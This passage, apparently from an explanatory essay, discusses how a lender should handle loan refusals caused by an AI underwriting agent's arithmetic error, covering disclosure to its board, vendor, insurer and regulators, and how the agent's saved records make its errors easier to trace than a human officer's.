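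The lender should report the fault to its board and the vendor, and promptly to its insurer, because late notice could jeopardize its coverage. No general American rule seems to require the lender to tell a regulator about refusals caused only by arithmetic errors. It may also hesitate to look for them, because a thorough search could produce evidence for someone who sues. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary self-tests from disclosure, but not an analysis of existing loan files.

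If an officer had treated every oven as a yearly cost, the error would be much harder to trace. The files might contain only the words "insufficient cash flow", and a colleague would have to underwrite each one again from the beginning. The lender also couldn't repeat the officer's original review, because the officer would remember the complaint. But the agent's advantage comes from its records. An officer who labels each payment in a spreadsheet leaves files that are just as easy to search. If an agent saves only its final memo, its errors are as hard to trace as those of an officer who writes only "insufficient cash flow".
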